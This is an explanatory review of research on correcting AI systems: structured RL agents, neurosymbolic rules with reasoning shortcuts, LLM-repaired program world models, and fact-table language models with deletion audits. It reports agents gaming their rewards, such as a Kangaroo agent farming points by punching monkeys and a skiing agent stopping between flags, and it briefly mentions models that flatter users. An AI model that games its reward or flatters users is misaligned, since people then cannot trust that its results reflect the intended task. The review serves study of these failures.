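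Suppose the opponent's paddle stops at height 120 and the ball is heading for height 60. An agent that follows the ball returns it, but one that lines itself up with the opponent waits at 120 and misses because its paddle is only 16 pixels tall.

### Taking the opponent off the list

To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. If they had removed it from a finished agent's list, the agent's decision tree would still have tested the missing value. The table shows scores in ordinary Pong, which run from −21 to 21, and how the same kinds of agent did against an invisible opponent. The paper charts the results against the invisible opponent but doesn't give exact scores.

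| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | – |
| Dense | 16.4 | About random |
| SCoBots, opponent on the list | 17.2 | About random |
| SCoBots, opponent removed, retrained | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The correction worked and didn't hurt ordinary play. It is also guaranteed to carry over to the invisible opponent if the agent's other inputs stay the same, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position can't tell whether the opponent is visible. Few corrections to dense models have this kind of guarantee.

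Delfosse and colleagues also describe a narrower correction, which is to remove only the distance between the two paddles. But if the heights of both paddles remain on the list, a network can recover the distance by subtracting one from the other. When the researchers removed all the relations in their tests, agents that used a neural network did significantly worse in only one of nine games, because the network could recompute what it needed. Agents that used a decision tree did worse in six.

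Removing the opponent entirely closes that bypass, but it also removes information that a good player uses to aim away from the opponent. The corrected agent won without this information by hitting steep shots that this particular opponent has trouble reaching. It would have no way to adapt its aim against an opponent that can reach them.

It is also unclear how much the correction depended on structure. Painting over the opponent's paddle in every frame and retraining a dense agent on the altered images would remove the same information, but the experiment did not include this comparison. A list of objects makes the deletion easier, especially in games where objects overlap or change shape, though a person who already knows about the shortcut may not need the list.

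### Corrections through the reward

Named relations also let a person correct an agent's goal. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so agents learn to do that instead. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving toward the joey, and the retrained SCoBots completed the level, which neither the dense agents nor the uncorrected SCoBots did.

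In a skiing game, the first attempt to guide the agent produced a new fault: a reward for its position relative to the next pair of flags taught it to stop between them. With an added reward for speed, the guided agent scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 for SCoBots without guidance and −4,336 for a human player. Both versions of the reward used correctly named objects and distances. The names made it easier to understand the mistake in what the person had asked for, but didn't prevent it.

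Changing the reward is also a less drastic way to correct the Pong agent. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping their paddles level with the ball, and report that these agents didn't rely on the opponent, even though it was still on the list.

The dense agents never received the extra rewards, so these results don't show that structured agents are easier to correct than dense ones. A program that knows where the objects are could compute the same rewards for training a dense agent, so the person writing the rewards needs access to the structure, but the agent doesn't have to contain it.

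Human guidance sometimes made the agents worse. In the other games, Delfosse and colleagues also removed information they considered unimportant. In Boxing, this included the fighters' previous positions, and the average score dropped from 97.1 to 69.0.

### Easier versions of familiar games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness beyond the one known shortcut in Pong. They used HackAtari, a program that can make more than 220 different changes to Atari games by overwriting the game's memory. In Pong, for example, it holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving toward the agent.

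Most of the changes should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. This matters because a lower score in a harder game wouldn't show that an agent had learned the wrong thing. To check, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people play 15 of the games. Each person practiced one original game, played it for 15 minutes and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. Everyone played the changed version last, so extra practice may account for some of the improvement.

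The agents had learned only the original games. The table shows typical scores for two dense agents, PPO and IMPALA, which differ in their learning algorithm. The object-based agents use the same algorithm as PPO, so PPO is the closer comparison for them.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stays still after its shot | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
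| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts disabled | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Boxing, player's fighter colored red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. With the cars stopped, the chicken only has to walk, yet several other dense agents scored zero or nearly zero. The result in Kangaroo fits what Delfosse and colleagues had found, since an agent that earns its points by punching monkeys loses its source of points when the monkeys are gone.

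Object-based agents handled color changes well, but an agent that receives object names and coordinates from the game's memory never encounters the new colors. With a detector that works from images, success would depend on whether the detector still recognized a red fighter. Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect detection by hiding 5% of objects and shifting positions by a few pixels. Agents with a neural network still learned to play about as well in every game but Kangaroo. However, random errors like these are easier to cope with than a detector that fails every time a color changes.

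When the changes affected how a game works, all the object-based agents lost much of their score in most cases. Naming the cars in Freeway doesn't teach an agent that a stopped car is harmless if every car in training was moving. The agent still learns its policy from the same games and rewards, so any pattern that always holds in training can become part of that policy, whether the input is pixels or a list of objects.

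Relative to those of expert human players, SCoBots' scores fell by about 20% across all the changes, the smallest drop of any agent by this measure. They lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games that people had also played. Other object-based agents lost more, so representing objects can't fully explain the smaller drop. The explicit relations and the decision tree may have helped, but Blüml and colleagues did not test them separately.

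An agent can lose a smaller share of its score than another and still play worse. IMPALA lost a larger share of its score than SCoBots, yet on average it still played above the level of expert humans after the changes. Its results were very uneven, though, and it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Someone choosing an agent would need to know both how well it plays and how often it loses much of its score, and neither agent is clearly better on both.

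IMPALA's result in Pong also weakens the case that structure prevents shortcuts. It scored 6 against the stationary opponent, within the margin of error of its original 9. It played worse than most of the other dense agents, but it evidently did not depend on the opponent's movement as they did. So a dense agent can avoid a shortcut that an agent with perfectly labeled objects learns, and training seems to matter at least as much as the form of the input.

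HackAtari measures how agents cope with changes to a game, and nobody corrected the agents between the original and changed versions. Its results are therefore relevant to preventing failures, but they don't show whether SCoBots would be easier to correct. Also, the human players already knew about cars, roads and boxing, while each agent had learned its game from scratch.

### Slots in models that plan

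More recent systems use slots in *world models*, networks that predict what will happen next so that an agent can plan. Vakhitov and colleagues' COMET does this for eight tasks, including some in which a simulated robot lifts a block or pushes a cube. Early in training, it scored higher on average than both dense and object-based competitors. COMET learns its slots without labels, so they are separate but unnamed.

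COMET also computes a score α between 0 and 1 for each slot and multiplies its decision-making network's attention to the slot by that score. Nishimoto and Matsubara introduced this mechanism. Both papers call the scores a measure of causality, but Vakhitov and colleagues caution that they are learned weights for relevance and don't identify causes. A high score for the cube means that the network draws on the cube's slot, but the cube may not be what should determine the action.

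These scores look like a convenient place to correct a shortcut. In a game like Pong, a person could set the opponent's α to 0 and block its direct influence on the decision. In COMET this would probably leave two bypasses. Before the slots reach the decision-making network, they pass through a transformer in which each slot can draw on all the others, so the ball's vector may already contain the opponent's position. The decision-making network also lets objects influence one another, with the attention between objects *j* and *k* multiplied by

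αⱼαₖ + (1 − αⱼ)(1 − αₖ).

If the opponent has a score of 0 and the ball has 0.9, the result is 0.1, so some information about the opponent can still reach the ball's vector and influence the decision. Nishimoto and Matsubara's decision-making network reads the slots before any transformer has mixed them, which avoids the first bypass but not the second. In both systems, the person would also have to find the opponent's slot and make sure it kept representing the opponent from frame to frame.

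The main comparisons in both papers measure how quickly and how well the agents learn. They don't test whether overriding a score fixes a mistake or whether the fix carries over to another task. Abbas and Seraj did test this kind of transfer in a robot. Their edit for a misread instruction also improved two other tasks, but the model they edited was dense.

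## Is a written rule or program easier to repair than a network?

In bottleneck models and object-based agents, training usually determines how the named parts lead to an answer. A designer can instead write that step as logical rules or a program. A person, or a language model that writes code, can then correct a fault by changing a line.

### Why one edit should reach every case

A *neurosymbolic* system applies written rules to the symbols that a neural network produces. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. The network uses a camera image to estimate the probability that each is present, and the rules determine whether the car should stop.

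DeepProbLog is one of the best-known systems of this kind. Put simply, it computes the probability of an answer *y* for an image *x* as

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x),

where the sum runs over every combination of symbols *c* that leads to *y* under the rules.

Suppose a designer writes the rule "stop if there is a red light" and forgets pedestrians. A pedestrian crosses while the light is green, and the network gives a probability of 0.1 for a red light and 0.9 for a pedestrian. The system gives "stop" a probability of only 0.1. Adding "or a pedestrian" to the rule raises that probability to 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. If the network already recognizes pedestrians, this edit needs no training, and it works for every image in which the network detects a pedestrian.

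Some systems use rules only during training. The *semantic loss*, for example, penalizes a network for breaking the rules, but the trained network runs without them, so changing a rule has no effect until someone retrains the network.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

The edit also depends on the symbols meaning what their names suggest. Labeling the symbols is expensive, so designers usually train these systems only on the right final answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system learns to give right answers using symbols that have the wrong meanings. This can be worse than leakage, because a symbol may stand for something else entirely.

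The XOR rule, for example, outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose a network reads the bits from images but mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. Two bits that differ still differ after the swap, so every answer is right. Then the task changes, and someone correctly replaces XOR with AND, which outputs 1 only if both bits are 1.

| Bits in the image | Bits the network reads | XOR output | Correct XOR | AND output | Correct AND |
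|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |

Two of the four answers are now wrong, even though the new rule is right. More XOR examples would not have prevented these errors, because the swapped network already answers all of them correctly.

The car can have the same problem. If its network reports pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing this network in an ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on with people in the road. Someone who discovered the swapped bits could rename them, but renaming can't separate pedestrians from red lights if the network uses one symbol for both.

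### How common shortcuts are, and what removes them

A shortcut is possible whenever different combinations of symbols lead to the same answer. In two-bit XOR, each answer comes from two pairs of bits, so a network that can read each of the four inputs as any pair has 2⁴ = 16 ways to get every answer right, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues tested a three-bit version, in which the answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. They trained three types of neurosymbolic system on every possible input and kept 30 models of each type whose answers were nearly perfect. All of these models had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of the models had learned one, depending on the type.

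Making the models read each symbol separately reduced the rate to zero on both tasks. For digits, a designer can do this by using the same network for each one. If the training data includes every pair, two copies of a digit *d* must add up to 2*d*, so the network can only read each copy as *d*. But sharing a network would not fix two-bit XOR, because the network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still give the right answer.

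Reading the digits separately also failed when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. The models scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but below 1 on the digits. No single remedy was reliable. When Marconato and colleagues combined digit labels, a penalty for using some digits much more than others, and a requirement to reconstruct the image, the digit score rose to over 96 for two types of system but only to 47 for the semantic loss. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also report that how a designer connects the rules to the network is critical.

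Training on a second rule worked much better. In a small test with three pairs of digits, models that learned only sums scored about 0 on the digits, models that learned only products scored between 38 and 78, and models that learned both scored at least 98. Similarly, training on AND as well as XOR would have ruled out the swapped bits. A designer who expects the rules to change could train the network on several rules from the start.

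Shortcuts also appeared in real driving scenes with 21 concepts. The table shows how well DeepProbLog predicted actions and concepts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and right actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Also penalized for uneven use of concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Also given concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Both additions | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Labels greatly improved the concepts but lowered performance on the actions by about three points. Designers had also hoped the rules would spare them the expense of labeling, and Marconato and colleagues' 2025 overview describes finding an effective remedy without labels as an open problem. A designer can at least check for the risk in advance. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines how to determine whether a set of rules allows shortcuts and how much computation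 that takes.

### Programs that a language model repairs

An agent's world model can also be a program rather than a network. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), GPT-4 writes such programs in Python for simple grid games. Each program takes a list of objects and a move, and predicts the next state and the reward. The agent records what happens after each move. When a prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the failed cases and revises the code.

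The revision must also predict all the earlier moves correctly. If it doesn't, GPT-4 tries again, up to 50 times, and the agent keeps the best version. Programmers use regression tests similarly, to check that a fix hasn't broken working code. *CASSANDRA* (2026) keeps a fix only if it also improves predictions for other recorded transitions, which discourages code that handles just the case that failed.

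In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built its program from the first 50 actions, while conventional deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps. The program also worked on levels with more boxes, although planning became too difficult at around five. GPT-4's training data probably included material about Sokoban, but that alone wasn't enough for it to play well, since it solved only 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves itself.

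One long program becomes hard to search for and debug in a more complex game. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore used hundreds of small programs, each covering something like "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". They combined the predictions as

p(next state) ∝ Π pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the weight of program *i*. Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that the player falls and another gives a 90% chance that the player stays up. With equal weights, they cancel out to 50%. If new observations reduce the second program's weight from 1 to 0.1, the probability of falling rises to about 88%. PoE-World deletes programs whose weights become very small, so it can remove a bad rule without rewriting the rest.

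PoE-World learned each game from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of play. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested it on altered versions of two games without a new demonstration. The altered Pong had three balls and three opponents. The altered Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to reach a key, had a new map and more enemies. The dense agent is again PPO.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
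|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World's rules carried over well between the two versions of Pong, since its score hardly changed. But it lost in both versions, and PPO with enough training played better even after its own score dropped by almost 16 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's planning succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts on the original level and 4 of 9 on the altered one. These results are for the whole set of programs, so they don't show how far any single repair transfers.

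### Does the program have to be modular?

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) comes closer to testing individual repairs. Its agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players have to discover. The agent writes one program to recognize objects and another to predict what they do, and it keeps notes in ordinary language about explanations it hasn't confirmed. With this system, Claude Opus 4.8's score on the 25 public games rose from 1.5% to 78.4%.

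One experiment changed how an existing object in a game behaved, then compared how much work it took to repair programs organized in three ways. The first design put all the rules in a single function, and the second put each object's rules in that object's own section of code. The third, more flexible design separated the rules only where the evidence supported doing so. It needed fewer edits and less rewriting than the other two.

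The design that strictly separated the program by object was the worst at predicting moves the agent hadn't encountered. When objects affected one another, it was hard to say which object a rule belonged to, and wrong early decisions about object types were very hard to undo. The flexible design's advantage mostly disappeared when new levels added mechanics that required changes throughout the program. So dividing a program into parts makes repairs easier only if the divisions match how the game works, though all of this evidence comes from one game.

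The agent may not need to keep such a program at all. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents that described each game in text with agents that also had to maintain a program. All of them could write and run code. With GPT-5.5, the text version did better than the basic program version at both levels of reasoning effort. The version that did best in every setting of the main study maintained a program and checked it against all recorded observations, though it used far more resources and its lead was sometimes narrow. It also had a fixed code template, so the checks may not account for all of its lead.

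A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed every public level at its highest effort with only the text description, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The games came out before the model, so they may have been in its training data.

### Program policies under matched conditions

A program can also serve as a policy, which chooses an agent's actions directly, as the SCoBots decision tree does. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), program policies for a racing game completed unfamiliar tracks on which neural policies crashed. If programs generalize better, that would be a good reason to expect that repairs to them also transfer better.

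Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, found that much of the difference came from the test conditions. The neural drivers had learned to go faster than the programs, so they had trouble with sharper turns. When the researchers halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks, only 13 of 30 learned to complete the easier training track, but 76% of those 13 completed one new track and 69% completed the other. Only four of 15 learned to complete the harder training track, but all four completed both of its test tracks.

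In a set of grid puzzles, the programs received only the neighboring squares as input, while one of the original neural policies received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local input as the programs, plus its own last action. After training on small grids, the network solved four of the five tasks perfectly on a 100 × 100 grid. The programs solved two perfectly and did worse than the network on the other three.

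When a parking space was made tighter, success at getting out of it fell from 26% to 16% for programs and from 86% to 18% for networks. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 tighter cases, and none of the networks did. Programs did much better than networks in a maze with few walls, where the agent has to remember where it has been. A language model wrote a standard search algorithm that works on a maze of any size, while the networks rarely solved even the small maze. But the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, so this comparison isn't quite fair.

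These experiments show that limiting what a policy observes and rewarding caution can account for some of the transfer that people attribute to written code. None of the experiments involved repairing a faulty policy.

### Faults outside the rules

A program is easiest to repair when one of its rules is wrong and someone has an example that shows the error. The program's author can find the line, change it and rerun every recorded case. But better rules for how a ball bounces don't help if the object detector loses the ball, and the detector has to be fixed separately. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch theirs by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games.

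Robots can check for some of these problems while they work. *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose program predicts the state of the scene after each step and compares it with a new observation. In one example, something has pushed an open drawer shut, so the program goes back and reopens it. This check catches a change in the world, but it can miss a perception error that affects the prediction and the observation in the same way.

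Missing rules are hard to repair because they cause no failed predictions until the relevant situation comes up. Courtis and colleagues compared their full agent with a version that lacked its method for choosing what to explore. In the nine games where the two completed different numbers of levels, the full agent discovered 920 distinct effects of its actions and the other 449. Both wrote nearly all the effects they discovered into their programs (99.9% and 96.4%), so the weaker agent's main problem was discovering the missing effects, not writing code for them.

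## Are facts easier to change when they are stored outside the weights?

If a model looks up a date in a table instead of recalling it, a person can correct the date by editing one entry, without changing the model's weights. This works only if the model has no other copy of the fact, either in its weights or elsewhere in the table.

### Teaching a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep the second copy out of the weights. They began with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample, each as an entity, a relation and a value, and a smaller model learned from this sample to mark the rest. The marked facts became the table of 54.6 million entries, and the training text gained a lookup just before each fact:

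Napoleon was born on (look up Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The date now appears twice, and training treats the two copies differently. The loss is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position *t*, and mₜ is 0 for tokens in a looked-up value and 1 for almost all others. Suppose the model gives the first copy of the date a probability of 1%. In ordinary training this would add −ln 0.01 = 4.6 to the loss, and the model could reduce it only by storing Napoleon's birthday in its weights. Here mₜ is 0, so it adds nothing. The second copy does count, but the date is now in the preceding text. A model that copies it with a probability of 99% has a loss of only 0.01. Training therefore rewards writing the right lookup and copying the result, and the model gains little by memorizing the date.

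When the finished model writes a lookup, a program turns it into a vector and compares it with the vectors of the table's entries. The program returns the value of the closest entry if the similarity is at least 0.6, and "unknown" otherwise. A lookup for "Napoleon, birthday" can therefore find the entry for "Napoleon, birth date".

The usual way to give a language model outside information is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model also holds many facts in its weights, and editing a document doesn't change those. After a correction, the model has two conflicting versions of the fact and may use the old one. Deleting the document still leaves the old version in the weights.

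### Small models with a large table

The largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch has 382 million parameters. The table compares it with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups, and with two much larger models. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can complete a factual sentence, and PopQA consists of questions about obscure people and things.

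| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382M | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| With lookups, 382M | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Same model, lookups switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The third row matters most for correction, because it shows that the model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences correctly without its table of facts, about three-quarters of the ordinary model's score. Some of these answers are probably guesses, since a sentence that begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" often ends in a common profession. But the model can still make those guesses after someone deletes the entry.

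### Forgetting invented authors

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors with 20 questions on each. A model learns about all the authors and then has to forget 5% of them. A statistical test compares its answers with those of a model that never learned about the forgotten authors. A p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting, although failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

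The researchers taught Llama 3.2 1B to use lookups, trained it on facts about the authors, and then deleted the relevant entries. The model passed the forgetting test with a p-value of 0.31, and its performance on everything else did not fall. Of six methods that remove facts by further training, only NPO passed (p = 0.14), and it lowered the model's score on other knowledge from 0.60 to 0.45.

TOFU is an easy test for a fact table, though. Its questions and answers are about fictional authors who appear nowhere else, and GPT-4o built the table from those same questions and answers. Facts about a real person or country would be harder to change because they appear in many entries, under several names.

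### What survives a deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested deletion on tables with more overlap. They asked the released 382M model each question under three conditions: with the table intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. A correct answer with lookups off came from the model's weights. If the model was right after the deletion only when lookups were on, something left in the table had supplied the answer.

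Suppose someone wants to delete the capital of the United States from this table:

| Entity and relation | Value | Deleted? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, capital | Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| USA, capital city | Washington, D.C. | Yes, if both names are on the list of aliases |
| Government of United States, seat of government | Washington, D.C. | No |
| United States, largest city | New York City | No |

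The audit's procedure deletes an entry only if its entity, relation and value all match the target or its listed aliases. "Government of United States" isn't another name for the country, so the third entry stays. When someone asks for the capital, the program returns the closest remaining entry. In one of the audit's examples, that entry was the seat of government, and the model still answered "Washington, D.C." In another, it was the largest city, and the model no longer gave the old answer but falsely answered "New York City" instead of saying that it didn't know.

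Replacing a value should be easier than deleting it, because the corrected entry is still the closest match for the usual question. The old value could still come back if someone worded the question differently, such as by asking for the seat of government. TOFU and the audit tested only deletion.

Raeesi and Roed used the released table and 12 small tables about countries, politicians and sports, which they built in four versions. The percentages below are averages over six wordings of each question.

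| Table | Right before deletion | Right after deletion, lookups on |
|---|---|---|
| Released table | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Small, one plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Small, facts under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Small, with similar entries that have other answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Small, with differently worded entries that have the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

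With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests (2,038 entries, each worded six ways), or about 14 times. So nearly all the surviving answers came from the table.

The model was right less than half the time even before deletion, and deleting an entry can't remove a right answer the model never gave. Accuracy after deletion was about two-fifths of its earlier level on the hardest type of table, but less than one-fiftieth on the released table. The released table's 0.7% is a rough estimate because it represents only 4 answers out of 600.

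The results behind the averages also vary widely. On the hardest countries table, between 23% and 46% of answers survived, depending on the wording. The matching politicians table scored about zero before any deletion, which suggests a fault in the table or the questions. Excluding that table would raise the 13.6% average to about 20%.

The audit's program returned the closest entry even when no entry reached the similarity cutoff of 0.6, which probably made survival more likely. Zhao and colleagues' design returns "unknown" in that case. Raeesi and Roed leave testing other cutoffs to future work.

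The 0.11% figure probably understates what the weights hold, because it counts only exact answers. In one test on countries, the model's output with lookups off contained an average of 18% of the words in the right answer, yet none of these cases counted as a leak. Some of the overlap may be common words or lucky guesses, but the T-REx score of 38.5% also suggests that the weights hold some facts.

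Raeesi and Roed conclude that how completely a fact disappears depends mainly on whoever maintains the table. They suggest storing alternative names as pointers to a single record, or deleting every entry within some distance of the target. Deleting by distance would remove the entry for the seat of government, but it might also remove the entry for the largest city, which is correct and should stay.

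### Lookups without words

Written lookups can fail even when nobody has changed the table. In a sample output from an earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' paper, the model looked up the year the footballer Ko Itakura joined a club. The program returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", instead of a year, and the model wrote "2013" anyway. The table has 8.5 million different relation names, or about one for every six entries, so a lookup is often worded differently from the entry it needs.

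*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written lookup with a vector. The model produces a single marker where it needs a fact, and the program uses the model's internal state at that point to query a table that pairs vectors with short pieces of text.

To make these queries work, training adds 0.25 times a second loss to the usual one. A language model writes a question for each fact in the training text, such as "When was Napoleon born?" Let *f* be the internal state at the marker in "Napoleon was born on", and *q* the state at the end of the matching question. The second loss is the average over all facts of

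−log( exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ) ),

together with the same calculation in the other direction. The sum covers all the questions in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when *f* is much closer to its own question than to the others, so different ways of needing the same fact should produce similar vectors.

A value can be any phrase, so the table can cover more than entities and relations. Wikipedia yielded about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million for a rebuilt version of the older method, and adding web text brought the total to 2.2 billion. The table below compares 360-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. TriviaQA and SimpleQA measure how well models answer factual questions.

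| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Written lookups | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookups off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Vector queries did much better than written ones on four of the five tests. The size of the lead on PopQA may depend on the question format, since Zhao and colleagues' own model scored 50.8 after they turned each question into a sentence to complete.

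Switching off lookups lowered the model's T-REx score well below the ordinary model's, which is good evidence that its training kept facts out of the weights. The TriviaQA and PopQA scores are less informative, because an ordinary model this small stores few of those facts anyway.

Feldman and colleagues examined 45 wrong answers on PopQA from a version of the model that was also trained on web text. In 32 cases the program returned the wrong entry, and in 12 the model never looked up the fact. In the remaining case, the model received the right fact but didn't use it. This suggests that a corrected entry will nearly always change the answer if the program finds it. Forcing a lookup before every answer fixed 101 answers and broke 63, a net gain of 38 on 1,399 questions.

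Storing facts in a table makes it easier to trace a wrong answer to the text it came from, but not always easier to correct it. The values are readable, and each entry is linked to a source document. But the table gets a new entry every time the annotated text states a fact, so a well-known fact may have thousands of entries, and correcting one leaves the rest unchanged. Feldman and colleagues tested deletion only on TOFU, where such duplication is rare.

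Fine-tuning may also stop new queries from matching old entries in the table, because the table's vectors come from the model's internal states, which fine-tuning changes. Feldman and colleagues describe adapting the table after fine-tuning as an open problem.

### Trained lookup or added retrieval?

Giving retrieved documents to an ordinary model is much simpler than training a new one, and on some tests it works better. Feldman and colleagues gave the models they had trained on web text four Wikipedia passages with each question.

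| Model, 360M | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary, with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Combining the table with the passages scored highest on every test, but it brings back a second copy of each fact, so someone correcting a date would have to change it in both places.

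These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show which system is easier to correct. Raeesi and Roed propose running their three conditions on ordinary models with retrieval, which would show how often an old answer survives in each model's weights. Until someone does this, the case for trained lookup over added retrieval rests mostly on how the training works.

Co-LMLM's score on SimpleQA is not directly comparable with those of well-known models, because the test is meant to measure what a model remembers and Co-LMLM had a table built from Wikipedia. It scored 21.7, in line with GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while an ordinary 360M model from another developer scored 17.9 with retrieved passages. On five tests of general language understanding, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1, compared with 69.9 for an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, itself tiny by current standards.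 The low leakage in these small models may not hold at larger sizes, because a larger model may memorize more from any facts that the annotation missed.

### Conclusions that depend on a changed fact

Looking up facts could handle the consequences of an edit better than changing the weights does. After an edit replaces Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as British prime minister, a model can find the prime minister's spouse without a second edit by looking up the prime minister and then Starmer's spouse. It could find the leader of the country where Big Ben stands in the same way. AlphaEdit and MEMIT, which edit the weights, both scored zero on this kind of question.

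This depends on the model splitting the question into steps, which small models may not do reliably. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues put multi-step reasoning outside the method's scope and considered added retrieval better suited to it. The audit also left out multi-step questions.

The table can also contain a fact's consequences as separate entries. A program that extracts facts from Wikipedia might store "Akshata Murty, known as, wife of the prime minister", and changing the entry for the prime minister would not update it. A maintainer would have to find every such entry, or store only the basic facts and have a program work out the rest.

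### What stays in the weights

Some facts are never stored in the table. Feldman and colleagues told the model that labeled their sample to skip facts nobody would need to look up, such as "Paris is the capital of France." Their annotation programs also missed 19 of 723 facts in a check of 25 documents. The loss mask doesn't cover these facts, so the model being trained can store them in its weights, and editing the table might not change its answers. The best-known facts may therefore be the hardest to correct this way.

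When a model flatters its users, relies on a shortcut or misreads an instruction, there is no wrong entry in the fact store to fix. Fixing an entry wouldn't remove an unwanted skill such as writing malicious code either. Deleting facts about particular programs might make the model worse at writing malicious code, but the ability to write code would still be in the weights.

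## Can training confine a capability to parts that can be removed?

Deleting an entry from a fact table removes one fact, but removing a skill or a whole subject, such as virology, means deleting weights that an ordinary model also uses for other things. Several research groups have therefore changed training so that a chosen capability ends up in weights set aside for it.

### Do ordinary models have detachable parts?

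In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for selective MLP neurons in three ordinary language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how active each neuron was on English, Spanish, Chinese and code, and separately on questions from four groups of school subjects. A neuron counted as selective if one of the four categories accounted for more than 60% of its activity, compared with 25% for a neuron with no preference.

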